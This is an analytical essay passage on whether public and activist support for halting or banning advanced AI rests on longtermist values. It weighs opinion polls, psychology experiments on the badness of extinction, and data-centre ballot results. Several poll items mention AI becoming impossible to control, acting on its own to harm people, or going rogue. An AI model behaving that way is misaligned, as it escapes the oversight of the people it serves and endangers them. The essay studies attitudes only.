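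Within effective altruism, longtermist belief and concern about AI go together. In *EA survey cause prioritization*, agreement with a statement about the long-term future, along with three related attitudes such as a willingness to back long shots, predicted support for longtermist causes quite well. On average, respondents would give 23.2 per cent of the movement's resources to AI risks, 16.0 per cent to other existential risks and 29.7 per cent to global health. But these answers concern budgets, and spending on AI safety is the mildest of the measures in dispute. A member could favour giving half the money to AI safety and still oppose a treaty enforced by airstrikes.

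Even a strong correlation between longtermism and support for a halt would not show which came first. Longtermists need some reason to believe that their actions now will affect the far future, and preventing extinction is an unusually clear way to do that if extinction is likely, soon, and from a single source. Someone who starts out afraid for her own life may therefore become a longtermist because she fears AI. A pollster who surveyed her later would find both views but couldn't tell that her fear had been enough to make her support a halt.

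Forum members argue, mostly from personal acquaintance, about how many people think the risk is high but have little interest in the distant future. Nanda and Vanessa are two such people, and Zabel said she knew relatively few who had come to full-time work on these risks without longtermism. These anecdotes come from people who chose to write posts, and they show that such people exist but not how common they are.

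### What the public says about bans

In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent said AI was moving too fast and 8 per cent said it was moving too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The same month, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Fifty-eight per cent opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

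Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has set rules, and to prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reported that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 per cent supported it. But when the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and an outright ban on more powerful systems, for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), they preferred standards by 66 per cent to 21. They preferred standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8.

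The two results don't contradict each other. Someone may support a ban when it is the only option offered and still prefer standards, and a ban on every more powerful system goes further than a ban on superintelligence. Each poll surveyed one group, once, in a country where the topic was all over the news. Still, anyone who quotes the 68 per cent as evidence that the public wants a halt should quote the 21 per cent too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports in its full headline that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it", even though most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

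The Sanders–Casar result bears on longtermism because two-thirds of voters accepted a permanent prohibition, which would alarm a longtermist like Bostrom. Some may have assumed that a later Congress could repeal it, but these voters don't seem to have been concerned about losing a future in space.

### Which reasons people endorse

The fullest list of reasons comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. In it, 64 per cent supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until developers prove it safe, and 30 per cent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, including a line about critics who "warn of extreme risks". They then rated six risks as reasons not to build it. The shares who called each one a good reason were:

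| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | All adults | Adults who know most about current AI | Adults who know least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Replacement of human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
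| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

The top five reasons in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* are within two points of each other, and the margin of error is 2.2 points. The institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, still singles out "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons. People who dislike the idea of superhuman AI seem to approve of any argument against it, and the arguments they approve of aren't necessarily the ones that persuaded them.

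The poll also cannot separate longtermist support for a halt from support based on near-term extinction risk. "Potential extinction of humanity" covers both eight billion deaths and the loss of everyone who would have lived later, so a respondent thinking only of her children would have ticked the same box as a longtermist. None of the other items mentions future generations.

Respondents' ratings of the benefits are more revealing, because they bear on how much people would mind waiting. Of those polled, 58 per cent called ending "disease, aging, and death" a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 22 per cent called it a bad one. Many more, 83 per cent, favoured curing diseases with AI at the level of human experts. So a fair number of Americans aren't sure they want the far longer life on which Bostrom's case for hurrying mostly depends. This fits Häggström's guess about how ordinary people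 would respond to an offer of a thousand years of life, though respondents didn't have to say what risk of death they would accept in exchange.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to find which beliefs predict support for restricting AI. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning advanced systems. So were people with more trust in government, while those who trusted AI companies and the technology itself were less supportive. The link with perceived risk fits advocates' own account of what motivates them. However, the study compares people at a single moment, so dislike of AI might produce both the sense of danger and the wish for a ban. It also examined trust and risk, not how much people cared about later generations.

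### Power bills and water

Voters have also restricted the data centres that AI runs in, for reasons that have little to do with extinction. On 3 November 2026, local ballot measures limiting data centre construction passed almost everywhere they appeared. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gave CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

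A survey earlier in the year had a similar result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 US citizens in February and March about new data centres in their own area. Of these, 49 per cent were opposed, most of them strongly, and 21 per cent were in favour.

If enough counties did this, developers would have less computing power, which is also the aim of MIRI's treaty. But people can vote for cheaper electricity without having an opinion about superintelligence. Those voters should be content if the data centre is built in the next state, which would not help someone who fears extinction. Some politicians combine the two causes. William Lawrence, who won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by speaking to fears about data centres, wants to pause both their construction and the development of AI models. He cited a possible bioweapon, authoritarians who entrench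 themselves with AI, and a rogue AI that takes down the economy. Those are dangers to people alive now, and he said that even a 5 per cent chance of them was too much.

### How bad would extinction be?

Polls about AI don't cover why extinction would be bad, but psychologists have studied the question using a version of Parfit's comparison between a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave participants three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most participants ranked them in that order from best to worst, including 83 per cent of British adults and 88 per cent of American adults, but only 66 per cent of a sample of Oxford students. Those who did were then asked whether the difference was greater between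 no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead, or between 80 per cent dead and extinction. Choosing the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, nobody died but 80 or 100 per cent of people became sterile. A third version added a reminder that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. The last version described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way". The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

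| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of a long future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The general public samples had 1,251 British and 855 American participants. The American results repeated the British ones, except that the effect of sterility was too small to be sure of. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims and forget about the long term unless reminded. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so the researchers suspect that more people would agree with Parfit if they reflected.

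That may be so, but many participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers were looking for, because the reminder told them, partly in bold type, to consider the long-term consequences. Neither explanation affects the result in the first row. Without prompting, about four in five members of the public judge a catastrophe mainly by how many people it kills, as someone who counted only present lives would.

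Participants who judge the first difference greater may still care about the future. Suppose a participant treats the loss of everyone who might have lived later as equal to some number of extra deaths. The first difference is then 80 per cent of the population, and the second is 20 per cent plus this extra number. She will call the second greater only if the extra number is more than 60 per cent of the population, or nearly five billion people. So a participant who sides with the majority might value humanity's future as highly as four billion lives, but not as highly as Bostrom's 10¹⁶. The question separates people who reason like Bostrom from everyone else, but it doesn't distinguish someone with no interest in the future from someone like Scheffler, who would find it dreadful if humanity ended.

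The last column is the best experimental evidence the critics have. Schubert and colleagues used a newsletter and social media groups to recruit 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. With the plain wording, 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad. Most of these people don't think about extinction the way the public does, whatever they say to the public. But the groups were tiny, and the study predates any campaign for a long halt. It also doesn't show whether they would have chosen other work if they had valued the future less, which is the point Nanda and Zabel make about themselves.

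The researchers asked a separate group of 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the premise that divides impersonal from person-affecting views. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 4.45, barely above the midpoint. People who agreed were a little more likely to think extinction bad, while those who expected the future to be better than the present were a good deal more likely to think so.

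### What the reasons look like from a list

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, gave participants a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. Participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Only the third is about the victims. So most people seem to focus on the number of deaths when they answer a plain question about numbers, but they agree that future generations matter a great deal when they read a list that includes them.

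Around two-thirds of participants in the United States and China said extinction within a century would be bad, and 21 to 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad. Some who chose neither may have found extinction too abstract to have a view about. The samples were online panels of 143 to 1,000 people, and researchers dropped 59 of the 202 Chinese participants for failing an attention check.

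Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction is this century and how likely it would have to be before preventing it should be governments' highest priority. The median American put the chance at 5 per cent and the threshold for top priority at 30 per cent. For the Chinese sample the figures were 15 and 40 per cent. These thresholds are far higher than a strong longtermist would set. They are probably also far higher than someone who counted only present lives would set, since a 30 per cent chance that everyone dies amounts to about 2.5 billion expected deaths.

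Two experiments tested ways to change how people prioritise extinction risk. In the first, half of the 1,000 participants began by saying how likely the death of a whole city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. They then set a lower threshold for human extinction, a median of 9.5 per cent against 20 per cent in the other half. But when they had to choose between reducing extinction risk and spending on health, schools, policing, transport or homelessness, their priorities were the same as the other half's. In the second experiment, participants took a course of 10 to 15 minutes in weighing probabilities against stakes. The course changed neither their thresholds nor their priorities, and it lowered their estimates of the risk.

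This should concern both kinds of advocate, who assume that people who accept the premises will move to the conclusion. Here, people revised a premise and kept the conclusion they had. When asked about extinction risk on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing it should be the very highest priority, but it came sixth when another group ranked eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Most poll questions about banning superintelligence also ask about a single issue on its own.

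Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction from any cause, not specifically from AI, and collected answers between 2022 and 2024. People who have since read about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers may well give higher figures.

### Longtermists in the general population

Another group of psychologists (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2023) tried to identify longtermists among ordinary people with a questionnaire, the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, which they based on philosophers' writings on longtermism. According to *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, which used the same scale, longtermism rests on three ideas: that the well-being of future generations matters, that humanity has vast potential if it avoids extinction, and that people today can shape what happens. High scorers thought extinction was worse than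 low scorers did, even in the distant future, and gave more support to policies meant to protect future people. The scale also distinguished self-described longtermists from other people.

*The case for longtermism* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) covers four main studies with 4,451 people, about a quarter of whom counted as longtermists. The longtermists worried more about climate change and gave stronger support to policies against it. The paper concludes that belief in longtermism goes with support for protective policies, which is roughly what critics suspect about AI. But climate change will do much of its damage after today's adults have died, whereas advocates of a halt expect AI to kill people within their lifetimes. A person can also agree with all three ideas on the longtermism scale without thinking that future people outweigh present ones. Many of those who qualified had probably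 never heard the figure of 10¹⁶ future lives and would be surprised by the conclusions some philosophers draw from it.

A correlation from this scale would be hard to interpret for another reason. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) tested, in six studies with 4,032 people, whether high scorers show more moral regard for others at various distances in time and in society and, as its title indicates, found that they do. If longtermists also care more about strangers who are alive today, they have more reason than other people to support a halt for the sake of present lives alone. Longtermists might then favour halts in a survey because they care about living people, but the critics would cite the result as evidence that support for halts rests on longtermism.

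A milder concern for future generations is common. *Responsibility to future generations*, an analysis of surveys from 34 countries, found that people were willing to give up some present benefits for those who come later, and that this willingness had almost no connection to politics, age or gender. In European surveys from 1988 and 2008 about protecting the environment, the share who expressed such concern ranged from 25 to 79 per cent. In one set, interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, while in another, people picked reasons from a checklist. Such differences make it risky to read much into how often people give a reason.

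### Which message people like

MacAskill relied on tests by Rethink Priorities to argue that longtermism appeals to the public at least as much as extinction risk does. In the comments on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he describes the messages that did best with educated members of the public in or before 2022. One was that the pandemic shows the need to prepare for threats to humanity's long-term future. Another was that, although any single threat is unlikely in a given year, your children or grandchildren will quite possibly face one. The third was a call for a good future for our children's children and their children. As labels, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk".

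The winning messages fit neither position in this dispute very well. None of the three mentions the chance that you and everyone you know will die within ten years, or the trillions of people who could be born in the future. Two mention grandchildren or great-grandchildren, which is roughly as far ahead as most people's concern reaches without philosophical prompting, judging by Coleman's list of reasons and the surveys on future generations.

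The tests can't show which argument makes people support a halt, because Rethink Priorities didn't test a message about AI. It did ask how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, and AI came last, though MacAskill didn't find this result very informative. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest AI would not come last today.

### What a better survey would ask

A pollster can find out which reasons people give and whether people who give them also support a measure. This can help test sweeping claims. For example, if most supporters of a ban in the general population scored low on longtermism, nobody could reasonably call their demand longtermist. Most of these polls don't include that comparison.

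The Coleman experiments suggest that the reasons people give on this subject can be quite different from the reasons that move them. A better way to find someone's motive is to change the facts in a hypothetical case and see whether her answer changes. Suppose a survey told half of its participants that an asteroid will certainly end humanity in 2150, and then asked everyone whether they would support a thirty-year halt to AI development at a 20 per cent risk of extinction. Nearly everyone now alive will be dead by 2150 anyway, so people who want the halt for themselves and their children should answer much the same in both groups. Longtermists told about the asteroid should be less supportive, because at most about sixteen billion more people would be born, and almost everything they wanted to protect would already be lost. A second version could say that doctors have learned to slow ageing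 without AI. Someone who counts only the living should then accept a longer halt, while a longtermist's answer should hardly change.

Such a survey of campaigners would be more interesting than another poll of voters, although many campaigners have argued about these matters for years and could tailor their answers because they would know what the questions were for. Even if a government knew their motives perfectly, it couldn't use them to decide whether to sign the treaty. About 30 per cent of people now alive would die during a thirty-year halt, even if Yudkowsky cared above all about reaching the stars.
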